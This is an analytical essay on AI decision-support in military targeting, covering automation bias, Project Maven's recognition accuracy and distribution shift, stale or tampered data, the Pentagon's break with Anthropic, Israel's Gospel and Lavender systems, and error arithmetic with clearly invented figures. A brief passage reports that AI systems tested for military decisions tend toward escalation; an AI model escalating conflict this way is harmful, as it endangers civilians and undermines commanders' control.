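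There is more research in medicine on what happens when software fails to give a warning. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants overlooked prescribing errors when the software gave no warning, and also acted on warnings that were wrong. Correct warnings, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors. Interruptions and more complex tasks did not affect automation bias, although the researchers had expected them to and overload is usually believed to make it worse. An armed force that adds automatic warnings to its target records should likewise expect staff to catch more of the flagged errors and perhaps pay less attention to unflagged records.

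### Losing the skill to disagree

To overrule a program that is wrong, an officer has to know enough to spot the error. Klaus warns that people who rarely assess reports by hand will lose the skill. That is plausible, but none of the experiments described here measured military planners' skills before and after they began to use AI. Such a study would also need to account for any decline that began before the planners used AI.

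According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven, believes targeting declined into a "moribund career field" over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. He said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill targeting jobs. This is one insider's judgement, but he promoted AI and also says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

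If Shanahan is right, AI cannot have caused the original loss of expertise. The shortage of trained people makes software both more attractive and more dangerous, because too few people can do the work by hand or question the software's output. Experienced analysts could lose their skills, and new ones who learn the job on Maven may never acquire them. RAND's proposed practice datasets would help, particularly if units also had to assess some targets regularly without the software.

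### Training and interface measures

Governments have so far focused on excessive trust. A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to reduce automation bias by training users. Kahn and colleagues argue that excessive trust and excessive distrust may need different remedies, because reducing one does not automatically reduce the other.

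Some experimental evidence supports letting people experience a system's mistakes during training. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring software, cites earlier research in which people who met system errors in a first training session later checked more and showed less automation bias. A Maven course could do the same with a few planted errors, such as a school recorded as a barracks. Too many errors might make trainees trust the program too little, since Horowitz and Kahn cite evidence that people become more distrustful after seeing even a highly reliable system fail. Trainees would also need to learn when the program tends to fail.

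On-screen explanations have a mixed record. They removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to act on the software's information, but accepting advice more readily helps only when the advice is right. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much mental effort, can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. This suggests giving officers the dated image and original report behind a recommendation, which they can check, rather than a fluent paragraph of reasons.

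Designers could also require officers to record their own judgement before the program shows its answer. The contrast between the cadets and the radiologists suggests this could help, but the two experiments differed in too many ways to prove it. Recording a judgement first would also use up some of the time that the software saves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reported that the remedies tested by then, including ones designed to encourage verification, had achieved little.

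Kahn thinks armed forces could handle automation bias better than private companies because they control user training, the rules for use and equipment testing. But that control could also make overreliance worse. If a unit's procedures require officers to accept any recommendation above a certain confidence level, officers who follow them will pass on the program's errors however well they understand automation bias.

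### A test on working staffs

Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, mid-career officers and other branches of the armed forces, as well as team-based experiments on the effect of standing procedures. For planning, the most important question is how often experienced staffs catch errors after weeks of using a program that is usually right. Researchers could answer this by running a long exercise in which targeting cells are randomly assigned to work with the real software, without it, or with the software and one of the proposed remedies.

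The organisers would write the scenario, so they would know the truth about every target. They could plant wrong recommendations at a low rate, perhaps 2 percent, and sometimes suppress a warning that the software would normally give. At that rate, 5,000 recommendations would include 100 wrong ones. If staffs caught half of those, the 95 percent margin of error on the catch rate would be

**1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) ≈ 0.10**

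or 10 percentage points either way. The real number would have to be larger, because one officer's decisions tend to resemble each other. To measure aversion properly, some cells would record their own answer first, and the researchers would count only the cases in which correct advice contradicted it. Other cells would see the advice straight away, as they would at work, because having to commit to an answer may itself change how people respond.

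Critics would have to reconsider if cells using the software caught as large a share of errors in the last week as in the first, and as large a share as cells working without it. If the catch rate fell as the run of good advice grew longer, the results from West Point and Israel would be weak evidence about daily use. In the final days, the organisers could switch the software off for everyone. If cells that had relied on it then did worse than those that had never used it, the difference would directly measure lost skill.

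## How data feeds and recognition software fail

How often an officer needs to overrule an AI-DSS depends on the information it receives. In the summer of 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used a program to scan satellite images, and it suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher (OODA Loop, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, 2024, citing a Bloomberg report). Between the satellite and the launcher, the information passed through a communications link, a recognition model and the soldiers' judgement, each of which can introduce an error or let one through.

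### Missing and delayed feeds

The simplest failure is a feed that stops. When one of Maven's many feeds drops out, the map may only show fewer symbols, and a road without symbols may be empty or may not be covered by any sensor. Delays are just as hard to see. A launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can be 13 kilometres away after 20 minutes, while its symbol stays at its last reported position. Designers can reduce both problems by shading the areas that no sensor covers and putting each symbol inside a circle that grows as the report ages.

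An enemy may also cut the links on purpose. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses US dependence on satellites, which has worried planners since China tested an anti-satellite weapon in the 2000s. Networks of many small satellites, such as Starlink, keep working when some satellites fail, but they help less when the enemy is jamming a headquarters' own receivers. The headquarters still has its last copy of the map, which can look as complete as it did before the link broke. Staffs that plan by voice radio lose contact too, but they can hear that the radio has gone silent.

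### How accurately Maven recognises objects

Reports more than six years apart each give a figure of about 60 percent for Maven. The earlier figure comes from December 2017, when analysts in the Middle East tried Maven's first algorithms on video from a small ScanEagle drone. Defense One (2017) reported that, a few days into the trial, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several software updates, the rate was around 80 percent. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the 80 percent figure.

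The better-known figure comes from the Bloomberg report of late February 2024. In tests, Maven identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and its success rate dropped in other environments. These results do not show that Maven got worse after 2017, because the algorithms had changed and the test images probably had too. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a comparable result from 2025 or 2026, so the 2024 figure is a poor guide to Maven's present accuracy.

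A single percentage also leaves the type of error unclear. A score of 60% could mean that the software found 60 of 100 enemy tanks and left 40 off the list. It could also mean that 60 of the 100 objects it labelled as tanks were tanks, and the other 40 were wrong entries. Wrong entries put civilians in more danger than missed tanks do. Operators can usually reduce one type of error, while increasing the other, by changing the minimum confidence score for marking an object.

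Analysts who outperform the software can still benefit from it. Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says that teams of five used to watch a single drone feed all day and still missed a lot. In Afghanistan, Maven began to pick up people whom the human screeners had not seen. Suppose that 60 and 84 percent are the shares of objects that the software and the analysts find, respectively, and that they miss objects independently. Together they would miss 6.4 percent (0.40 × 0.16). The real share would be higher, because some objects, such as a vehicle under trees, are hard for both to see. The gain would also disappear if the analysts stopped searching the whole image and only confirmed what the software had marked, because they would then find at most 60 percent.

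### Snow and damaged tanks in Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to help US European Command set up a targeting cell. Manson says that the algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of her book, adds that they also had trouble recognizing Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off. These are cases of distribution shift, in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data.

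The cell gathered more satellite images and asked Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division for better algorithms. Engineers retrained the models overnight on images of the long column of tanks trying to reach Kyiv, and the software began to find targets. This speed is an advantage, because no army could retrain all its analysts overnight. But the software was least reliable in the first days of the invasion, when the Ukrainians badly needed help. A few launchers hidden among farm buildings would also give engineers far fewer examples to train on than a column of tanks on a main road.

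Recognition software also needs accurately labelled training images. One algorithm might need 10,000 of them, according to the review, and the programme had more than 1,500 algorithms before it cut them to two dozen in 2021–22 for use in Ukraine. If people labelling images in a hurry mark burnt-out tanks as working ones, the model will learn to propose wrecks as targets.

Even a well-trained model can become less accurate over time, which Manson calls "algorithmic drift". An enemy may repaint its vehicles or bring in new equipment while the model stays the same, so test results need dates as much as target records do.

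### A confidence score in a new setting

Many systems show a confidence score beside each label. The score can mislead even when the model recognises objects as well as it did in testing, because the share of correct labels also depends on what else is in the area.

Suppose developers test a model on a range with 1,000 vehicles, half of them tanks. The model labels 450 of the 500 tanks and 50 of the 500 other vehicles as tanks. Of its 500 "tank" labels, 90 percent are right, so the developers set the screen to show "tank, 90%". A planning staff then uses the model in a farming district, where only 50 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks and the rest are mostly tractors and lorries.

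| Invented example | Test range | Farming district | Same district in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks among 1,000 vehicles | 500 | 50 | 50 |
| Tanks labelled "tank" | 450 | 45 | 30 |
| Other vehicles labelled "tank" | 50 | 95 | 190 |
| Share of "tank" labels that are right | 90% | 32% | 14% |
| Confidence on the screen | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the farming district, the model still finds nine in ten tanks and mislabels one in ten other vehicles as tanks. But there are so many other vehicles that most of its tank labels are wrong. In snow, the model also gets worse at recognizing vehicles. An officer who reads "90%" in either case will be far too confident. To correct the score, the staff could have analysts check a random sample of 100 local detections against better images and replace the figure with the share that were right.

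Manson heard a related argument about a possible war in the Pacific. Some in the US military would accept less accurate algorithms in waters that civilian ships had been told to leave, because nearly everything still there would be hostile. This assumes that the civilian ships have left. The argument was mostly about drones, but it also applies to software that gives advice.

### Records that lose their dates

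A record of a building can have several dates: when a satellite took the image, when an analyst identified the building, and when someone entered that identification in the database. Suppose an analyst identified a barracks in 2013 and a technician copied the record to a new system in 2025. If the merged display shows only the latest date, a twelve-year-old identification will look new. No public evidence shows that this happened at Minab. The unlinked databases there were a different problem.

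Merging data feeds can also make one report look like two. Suppose an analyst writes that a warehouse holds missiles, and a colleague repeats this in a summary. If the software takes in both documents without tracing where the claim came from, it may treat the summary as confirmation. A language model that condenses the two could then write "multiple reports indicate missiles at the site", without showing how old the claim is or that it came from a single source.

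Software is good at catching old data when each record has the date of the last observation and a rule for how long such an observation stays useful. It can then sort thousands of records by age in seconds. If it also has a recent image, it can look for signs of change, such as a new wall or entrance. Without the date or a recent image, it has nothing to compare, and the old record appears on the map with the same symbol as one from that morning.

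### Deception and tampering

Armies have long used decoys, and an inflatable tank may fool an analyst as easily as it fools a program. Other tricks work only on software. A pattern on a vehicle's roof, for instance, might mean nothing to a person but cause a model to mislabel the vehicle. The ICRC warns that armed forces must always expect such techniques in war, and that the techniques often produce errors human operators cannot detect.

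An analyst who looks at the original image may recognise the painted pattern as a trick but still mistake the inflatable tank for a real one. A second type of sensor could expose the decoy, for example by showing that it gives off no engine heat. Cross-checking therefore works best when the second source would not fail in the same way. A second model trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake. The ICRC notes that developers can update some systems while they are in use. Updates can help these systems respond to an enemy's new tricks, but earlier test results may no longer apply.

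An enemy with access to the command system would not need to fool a sensor. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at the US Army, signed an internal memo about a prototype called Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The defence company Anduril had won a $100 million contract to build it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Stone, reporting for Reuters, quotes the memo: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". The Army also could not verify that the software was secure.

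Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an enemy was likely to gain lasting access without detection, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025). ExecutiveGov also quotes him criticising a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". With weak access controls, an intruder could read or change a planning staff's plans. Without a record of users' actions, staff who found a false entry could not tell who had made it or what else that person had altered.

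Anduril replied that the memo gave "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns as part of normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reports the Army's statement that it has mitigated several of the risks. All three replies come from the organisations responsible, and no independent retest seems to be public. Still, the Army's reviewers found the faults in an early prototype, when a review is most useful, and there is no public evidence that an enemy exploited them. NGC2 is a different system from Maven, so the memo is not evidence about Maven's security.

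### The loss of a supplier's model

A military system can also lose a component because of a contract dispute. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in late February 2026, Claude was part of Maven and the war with Iran was about to begin. Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic "effective immediately". Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* cites two people who said Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software.

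By September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that Maven had moved to other models "months ago" and that the whole transition was about 90 percent complete. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact.

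Both men have an interest in describing the change as painless, and neither published error rates for the old and new models. A prompt that produces a careful summary with one model may not do so with another. Palantir could have checked for this by running both models on the same material for several weeks and having analysts examine every difference. It is not publicly known whether it did.

The legal dispute continues. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the California ruling in August blocked only one of the labels. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the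 case. On November 18, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending in late November, and Morse thinks the court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The appeals court's majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that the department considered authorised. Seventeen former national security officials argue that expelling the supplier is the greater danger. In a court filing described in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they note that the Pentagon is still interested in Claude Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities. In either case, a planning staff could lose a tool in the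 middle of a war for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

Michael concluded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. Having several models makes it easier to replace one, although the Pentagon then has to test each. Palantir would be much harder to replace. In March Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg decided to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding. The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* describes the decision as locking in the use of Palantir's technology across the US military. Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, told Manson that a vendor that becomes too essential may stop innovating or raise its prices. For cloud computing, the Pentagon first sought one provider and ended up with four. It is less clear that several companies could share the platform that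 joins the data.

### What people notice

Planning without AI has many of the same faults. Hand-kept databases go out of date, and their owners often keep them separate. Before the Belgrade embassy strike, the databases all listed the embassy's old address. A paper file is harder to alter remotely than a networked one, but it can also go unchecked for years.

A person may, however, notice something for which the database has no field. An analyst might see children's bicycles outside a supposed barracks, or recognise a building from an earlier posting. Someone did notice the change at Minab in 2019. Such observations are valuable because nobody has to predict them and write a rule, but somebody must look at the site and have a place to record the doubt. Language models could help if they have access to these free-text notes, since they can search thousands of them and an ordinary database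 cannot interpret them.

### Remedies for bad data

Date stamps are probably the easiest remedy. Each record would carry the date of the last observation and the date of entry, and copying the record would change neither. The display could fade a symbol as its information aged. But an officer can still approve a target that carries a warning, as the reported warnings before Minab show. A stricter rule would keep an old record off the strike list until someone had checked the site, but it would also delay valid strikes.

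**Source tracing** links every claim to the image or report it came from. Staff could then see when two apparent confirmations rest on the same report, and find every plan that used a false entry. Some sources are too secret to show to all users, so the display might have to give only the number and age of independent sources. The security faults in the NGC2 memo are also relevant, because the links are only as trustworthy as the system that stores them.

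A staff can return to manual planning when links are lost or models are withdrawn, provided that its people have practised it and have recent copies of the essential records. A unit that prints its protected-site list once a year will be working from old data. The staff will handle fewer targets manually, so commanders have to decide beforehand which ones can wait.

**Checking public maps** could identify schools, clinics and embassies missing from military records. The maps have gaps, especially in poor or closed countries, and an enemy could add a false clinic. A match should therefore lead to a closer look, and the lack of a match should never count as proof that a building is military. Staffs would also need to search a downloaded copy, since a burst of online searches could reveal which sites they were considering.

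### A test of the whole chain

An exercise could show whether merged data makes a staff more or less likely to plan from false information. All the planning cells would work through the same scenario, half with the merged display and half with the older, separate tools. The organisers would plant faults, for example by freezing a feed, removing a date, adding a decoy, altering an entry or swapping the language model. They would count the faults each cell noticed before the commander approved the plan and measure the time the cell lost to false alarms.

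Those results would need weighting by how often each fault occurs in real operations. If one kind of fault occurs *r* times per 1,000 records and staffs notice a share *d* of them, then *r* × (1 − *d*) faults per 1,000 records go unnoticed, as in the formula for uncaught errors. Adding up all the kinds gives the total.

This example, again with invented numbers, counts only outdated records and tampering. With separate tools, 40 in 1,000 records are out of date and staffs notice 30 percent of them, which leaves 28 unnoticed. Tampering makes one more record false, and staffs notice it half the time, so on average 28.5 bad records go unnoticed. In the merged system, tampering affects ten records and staffs notice one, which leaves nine. If date warnings help staffs notice 80 percent of the outdated records, eight of those remain and the total is 17, so the merged system is safer. If merging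 strips the dates and staffs notice only 20 percent, 32 remain and the total is 41, which is worse than with separate tools.

The exercise could supply *d*. To estimate *r*, the Pentagon would have to recheck a random sample of live records against recent images and log every feed failure and intrusion it found. The log would not include undetected tampering, so the organisers should repeat the calculation with a much higher rate of tampering and see whether the merged system still performs better.

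## What speed and volume do to errors

A staff can lower its error rate and still make more errors if it handles more targets, because the number of uncaught errors is N × p × (1 − c). The figures below are invented and describe one staff before and after it adopts an AI-DSS.

| Invented example | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Targets a day (N) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of recommendations that are wrong (p) | 5% | 2% |
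| Share of wrong ones that checks catch (c) | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that any one target is an uncaught error | 1% | 1% |
| Uncaught errors a day | 1 | 10 |

The software is wrong less than half as often as the old staff was. But reviewers now have less time for each target and catch a smaller share of the mistakes, so the risk of an error on each target stays at 1 percent. With ten times as many targets, there are ten times as many errors a day. To get back to one error a day, reviewers would have to catch 95 percent of the wrong recommendations, and they caught only 80 percent when they had a tenth as many targets to review. If they still caught 80 percent, four errors a day would get through.

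Errors per day can be a misleading measure, though. If a commander is going to strike all 1,000 targets anyway, the old staff also makes ten errors, spread over ten days. But the slower campaign gives people time to learn from the first errors. A report on the second day that a bomb has hit a clinic might lead someone to the faulty database while 800 strikes remain.

The faster staff may also go beyond 1,000 targets. Once it finishes its list, commanders can ask for more, and the additional targets will often be the ones that looked least certain at the start. In that case the error rate p rises along with the number of targets N, and the rate measured on the first list will understate the rate on the second.

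### Reported volumes and the time they leave

The US struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. By the 32nd day the Trump administration put the total at 11,000, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). That averages about 320 targets a day after the first. Manson, the Bloomberg reporter, said in the same broadcast that AI was not solely responsible for the first-day figure.

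Manson has also said that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, GZERO Media reports. CSIS also reports a fivefold gain from language models, but it cites an unnamed official in Manson's book, so it doesn't independently confirm her figures. Staff may also reject many of the targets a system processes.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports, based on interviews with members of the 18th Airborne Corps and contractors, that a cell of 20 people matched one of more than 2,000. The Corps did this in exercises, some of which ended with live fire at practice targets. Army leaders now hope to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco gives no error rate for either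 cell.

In a clip that Democracy Now! played, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas in the Iran war one person planned twice as many in two weeks.

None of these sources includes how long anyone spent checking a target. The table gives an upper limit on that time, assuming that one person reviews each target and that reviewers spend all of a 12-hour workday on reviews.

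| Reported or hoped-for pace | Assumed reviewers | Time per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets a day | 20 | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 targets a day | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 targets in two weeks (Sankar) | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | 20, all on duty | 72 seconds |

By comparison, if Sankar's figures for 2003 are right, even 50 planners working 40 hours a week would have had 52 hours for each target.

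These are not estimates of what happened in Iran, because Central Command had far more than 20 people and planners had chosen many of the opening targets before the war. Review times also vary, from perhaps a minute to confirm a launcher alone in a desert to an afternoon for a building in a town. But giving each of 1,000 targets two hours of human review in a day would need 167 people on 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 targets would need 833. A command that wants the higher volume without the extra people must accept shorter checks or trust software to do some of the checking.

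### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 is the most detailed public case of a force increasing its volume in this way. Israeli forces used Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), said analysts used to find 50 new targets in Gaza a year and Gospel produced 100 a day, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the NZ Herald. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

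The most serious allegations concern Lavender and come from six Israeli intelligence officers, whose accounts appeared in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) and The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). They said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked several hundred of the people it had marked and found that 90 percent were correctly identified. The army then reportedly let officers adopt the list without looking at the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to make sure the target was a man.

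If 10 percent of 37,000 entries were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who did not belong on it, and a check of their sex would not have caught the men among them. No public figure shows how many people on the list the army attacked, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The 90 percent figure also implies 33,300 correct entries, which is more than the 25,000 to 30,000 members of Hamas's military wing in pre-war US and Israeli estimates cited by The Guardian. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender also marked, may account for the difference, or the people checking the sample may have used a looser definition of a militant than the one behind the estimates.

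The IDF rejects this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that it uses no AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that analysts must verify every target independently. This statement is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. According to +972 Magazine, he described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, and said his unit ranked the results and set the threshold for attack. He also stressed that people made the final decisions. In November 2023 the IDF acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

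The Post's later investigation describes more varied checks. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory", and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of supporting human intelligence. The army cut this to one when the war began, and a soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration.

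Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation as a reason to doubt reports that decisions took seconds, and to stress commanders' thresholds instead. It supports the point about thresholds better than the doubt about speed. It found that some checks took much longer than 20 seconds, but that at times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

Commanders appear to have had some choice about how long to spend on each target, given their staff numbers. Suppose that 100 of the 300 soldiers were on duty at any time and all of them vetted targets. Checking 37,000 names would have taken them about two hours at 20 seconds each, less than a day at three minutes each, and eleven weeks at five hours each. They therefore had time for a short check of each name even in the first weeks, but fully investigating each one would have meant a much slower campaign or a much shorter list.

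Commanders also decided the length of the list. One officer told both outlets that the number of names depended on "where you set the bar", and that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. In a hypothetical case, a high threshold marks 10,000 people, 5 percent of them wrongly, which makes 500 errors. Lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people with weaker evidence against them, 30 percent of them wrongly marked. The list grows by half, but the number of errors quadruples to 2,000.

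Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine likewise attributed the destruction in Gaza to human decisions. Officers set the threshold, relaxed the checks and, according to two of the six sources, accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. But the software gave them a choice they had not had before, because analysts who found 50 targets a year could not have produced tens of thousands of names at any threshold.

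### Records that would show whether checks kept pace

Neither the IDF nor the Pentagon has published the data needed to tell whether reviewers caught as many errors when volume was high as when it was low. Much of it might be easy to collect, since Maven already carries requests between analysts, commanders and firing units. For each target, investigators would need to know when it entered the system, who opened the file and for how long, which images and reports they viewed, and who approved or rejected it. They would also need the number of reviewers on duty and a dated record of every change to the threshold or the checking rules.

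These logs would record how much checking took place but not how good it was. If reviewers rejected 8 percent of targets on quiet days and 1 percent on busy ones, the software might have been making better suggestions on the busy days, or the reviewers might have been missing more of the bad ones. To find out which, a separate team could take a random sample of approved targets and spend several hours checking each, using only the information available at the time. The team should not know whether a target came from a quiet day or a busy one.

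The sample would have to be large to measure a low error rate precisely. If a check of 1,000 approved targets found ten errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent. The several hundred names that Israeli analysts reportedly checked were enough to estimate a 10 percent error rate to within a few points, but that estimate applied only to the threshold in use that day.

### One fault in many targets

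The average number of errors can hide errors that share a cause. Suppose a staff strikes 20 targets a day with no further checks. If each target independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the staff averages one wrong target a day. The average is the same if a single fault, such as a corrupted map file, has a 5 percent chance each day of making all 20 wrong.

| Chance on a given day | Separate faults | One common fault |
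|---|---|---|
| No wrong targets | 35.8% | 95% |
| One to three wrong | 62.6% | 0% |
| Four to 19 wrong | 1.6% | 0% |
| All 20 wrong | practically 0% | 5% |
| Expected number wrong | 1 | 1 |

A commander would probably prefer the second system as long as it seemed to work. It has a 36 percent chance of running for 20 days without an error, and after such a run the staff might reasonably start to relax its checks. When faults are separate, errors occur on most days, so the staff has a reason to stay careful.

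However, spot checks catch a shared fault more easily. If an officer thoroughly examines just one of the 20 targets, the check will reveal a fault that affects all of them, but it has only a 5 percent chance of finding an error that affects a single target. This works only if the officer uses a source that does not share the fault, gets the answer before the aircraft release their weapons, and has the authority to stop the whole batch. Giving the officer that authority is easy, but getting the answer in time becomes harder as the cycle speeds up.

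Lavender may have had a fault of this kind. A source who worked with the team that trained it told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry labelled as Hamas operatives. A model that learned from their phone habits would be more likely to mark other civilians with similar habits, and checking that the people marked were men would not expose the mistake.

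The Post describes another possible case, in which a unit had to estimate how many civilians were still in about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Its software used phones connected to a nearby mast to count the people present in a district, then divided that count by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 percent or less, a green light appeared and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier who described this to the Post objected that the formula ignored children without phones and phones that were switched off.

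In a hypothetical district of 4,000 residents where the mast registers 900 phones, the formula gives 22.5 percent and the light is green. If each phone belongs to a family of four who have all stayed at home, 3,600 people are still there. A power cut that drained most of the phones would turn the light green for every building in the district. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes an Israeli tool that used phone locations to monitor whether people had left northern Gaza, so staff who consulted both might have mistaken one source of data for two. Without AI, the Post adds, the army might have phoned residents to ask whether they were at home, which would have been more accurate but far slower.

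### Errors that carry into the next cycle

A wrong strike can also lead to further wrong strikes. After an attack, analysts using Maven examine the damage and can store their assessments in the same system. If a school is listed as a barracks, an analyst who sees a collapsed roof may enter "barracks, destroyed", and a second entry then supports the false label. If half the building is still standing, the analyst may recommend another strike.

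The first error can lead to others. Software that looks for links between sites may also classify the places that the "barracks" staff visit as military. Engineers who retrain a recognition model on past strikes may include the school as an example of a military building. No public record shows how often this happens, but it can happen whenever people treat an approved target as a confirmed one.

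Speed matters because corrections take time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each wrong target leads to an average of half a wrong target in the next cycle, and that investigators need three days to discover the original mistake. A staff with a 72-hour cycle learns of the mistake before the next round and has made one error. A staff with a 24-hour cycle has completed three rounds by then and made 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 errors. If nobody ever discovers the mistake, the total approaches two. If each error leads to an average of one or more further errors, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes.

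Faster damage assessment would help only if it included checking whether the target matched its record. After Minab, the campaign went through many cycles without the review stage that normally includes this check.

### Escalation and the 1983 false alarm

When two armed forces both respond quickly, each can mistake the other's reaction for proof that its fear was justified. Suppose one side's software wrongly classifies an exercise as preparation for an attack, and that side moves its missile launchers out of their bases. The other side's software reports the launchers, so its commanders put their aircraft on alert. The first side now sees the alert as a second sign of an attack, although its own error caused it.

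If it takes six hours to confirm that a military exercise was only an exercise, two staffs that need eight hours to respond will find out before either has moved. Two staffs that respond within 30 minutes could make 12 moves in that time. Manson told GZERO Media that the US military knows AI is prone to escalation and does not yet have sufficient fixes. Researchers have tested language models directly for this tendency. Even without it, two cautious systems could produce the same sequence of moves if their operators reacted fast enough.

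The best-known case of a person interrupting such a sequence did not involve AI. On September 26, 1983, during a period of high superpower tension, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the US had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said he did so because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

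Petrov was not certain when he made his report, and he knew he had been right only minutes later, when no missiles had arrived. Waiting helped because it gave evidence from outside the satellite system time to arrive. It would have helped much less if the radar had relied on the same satellites. More time with the same maps would not have prevented the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

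One famous success is a weak basis for a general rule of waiting. If the attack had been real, Petrov's doubt would have deprived Soviet leaders of much of their warning time. It is also unclear whether a different report would have led to war, because other officers and the political leadership would still have had to decide. The case does support keeping a second, independent source and enough time to consult it before an irreversible step. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* lists early warning among the possible strategic uses of AI, and notes that few details exist about how armed forces use AI at that level.

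### What slowness costs

Supporters of faster planning reply that slow planning also kills people, because it fails to prevent some attacks. According to CSIS, some drones filmed around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody watched the footage. Any sign of a bomb-maker, or of a family moving into a building on the target list, went unseen. Manson told Democracy Now! that in Ukraine, US analysts passed on the position of what they believed was a mobile Russian missile launcher, and Ukrainian forces hit it 18 minutes later. If the staff had taken several hours, the target would probably have moved, and the missile would have hit an empty field or whatever had since arrived there.

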